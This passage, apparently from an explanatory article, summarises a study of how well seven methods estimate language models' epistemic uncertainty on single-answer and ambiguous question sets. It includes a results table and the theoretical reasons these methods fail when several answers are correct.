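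They tested seven methods on Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. Four methods use a model's outputs: semantic entropy, the probability of the most likely answer, a version of entropy that gives relevant words more weight, and repeated prompting that feeds earlier answers back to the model. Two others train a small predictor, either linear or a two-layer network, on the model's internal activations. The last method computes the mutual information of an ensemble of Llama, Gemma and Qwen models. Each score in the table is the chance that a method correctly ranks two questions by their true epistemic uncertainty, so guessing scores 0.5. The table gives the lowest and highest scores across six models.

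| Method | TriviaQA (one right answer) | MAQA | AmbigQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Most likely answer | 0.69–0.79 | 0.49–0.56 | 0.56–0.64 |
| Relevance-weighted entropy | 0.73–0.86 | 0.51–0.62 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Repeated prompting | 0.69–0.90 | 0.53–0.60 | 0.56–0.66 |
| Linear predictor | 0.65–0.75 | 0.57–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |
| Two-layer predictor | 0.69–0.80 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.61–0.62 |
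| Ensemble mutual information | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |

The ensemble was among the best methods on TriviaQA but no better than guessing on MAQA. On the most ambiguous questions, many of the methods ranked uncertainty in the wrong order more than half the time.

The theoretical reason starts from the case with one right answer, where the true epistemic uncertainty is $-\ln p(\text{right answer})$. If a model spreads its probability so widely that no answer gets more than 0.4, the right answer can't get more than 0.4 either, so the uncertainty is at least 0.92. High entropy therefore guarantees high epistemic uncertainty. A model with low entropy can still be confident and wrong, but not often if its average loss is low. Mutual information can't exceed the entropy of the pooled prediction, so high mutual information also guarantees high epistemic uncertainty.

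The guarantee no longer holds when a question has several right answers. Suppose three models answer the fire question, one always with heat, one with fuel and one with oxygen. Their mutual information is ln 3, or 1.10, the maximum for three answers. Yet the pooled prediction gives each answer a probability of a third, which is almost exactly right, so its epistemic uncertainty is close to zero. If the question had only one right answer, the same three predictions would mean an epistemic uncertainty of 1.10. Tomov and colleagues prove more generally that the probabilities in any single prediction could be exactly right for one true distribution and badly wrong for another, so no calculation on those probabilities alone can distinguish the two cases.

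They did not test Hamidieh and colleagues' gap, but it also fails on the fire example. Each of the three models repeats one right answer that differs from the other models' answers, so all three have a large gap even though they are all right. Hamidieh and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method.

How much this matters depends on what the user wants to know. On AmbigQA, Hamidieh and colleagues' sum detected wrong answers with a score of 0.753, because they counted any listed answer as correct. Tomov and colleagues also require the model to give each correct answer the right probability. For the name of a princess in the film *Frozen*, they use counts from Wikipedia, which give Elsa a probability of 0.67 and Anna 0.33. A model that answers Elsa 95% of the time and Anna 5% is always correct, but its epistemic uncertainty under their definition is 0.39. Someone who needs one acceptable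 answer can ignore this error in the probabilities. A doctor who asks which drugs suit a patient may need to know that the model leaves out good alternatives.

Wikipedia's counts are also a debatable standard for the right probabilities. Counts from two other text collections gave similar distributions, but Tomov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown language models approach these frequencies as their training data grow.

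They conclude that developers should train models to represent their own uncertainty instead of trying to extract it afterwards. One approach they cite trains a model on joint distributions, such as the probabilities of pairs of answers to the same question. A model that has learned that heat, fuel and oxygen are all correct answers should assign the same probabilities to the second answer whatever the first was. If it has not learned this, the first answer gives it new information and should change those probabilities.
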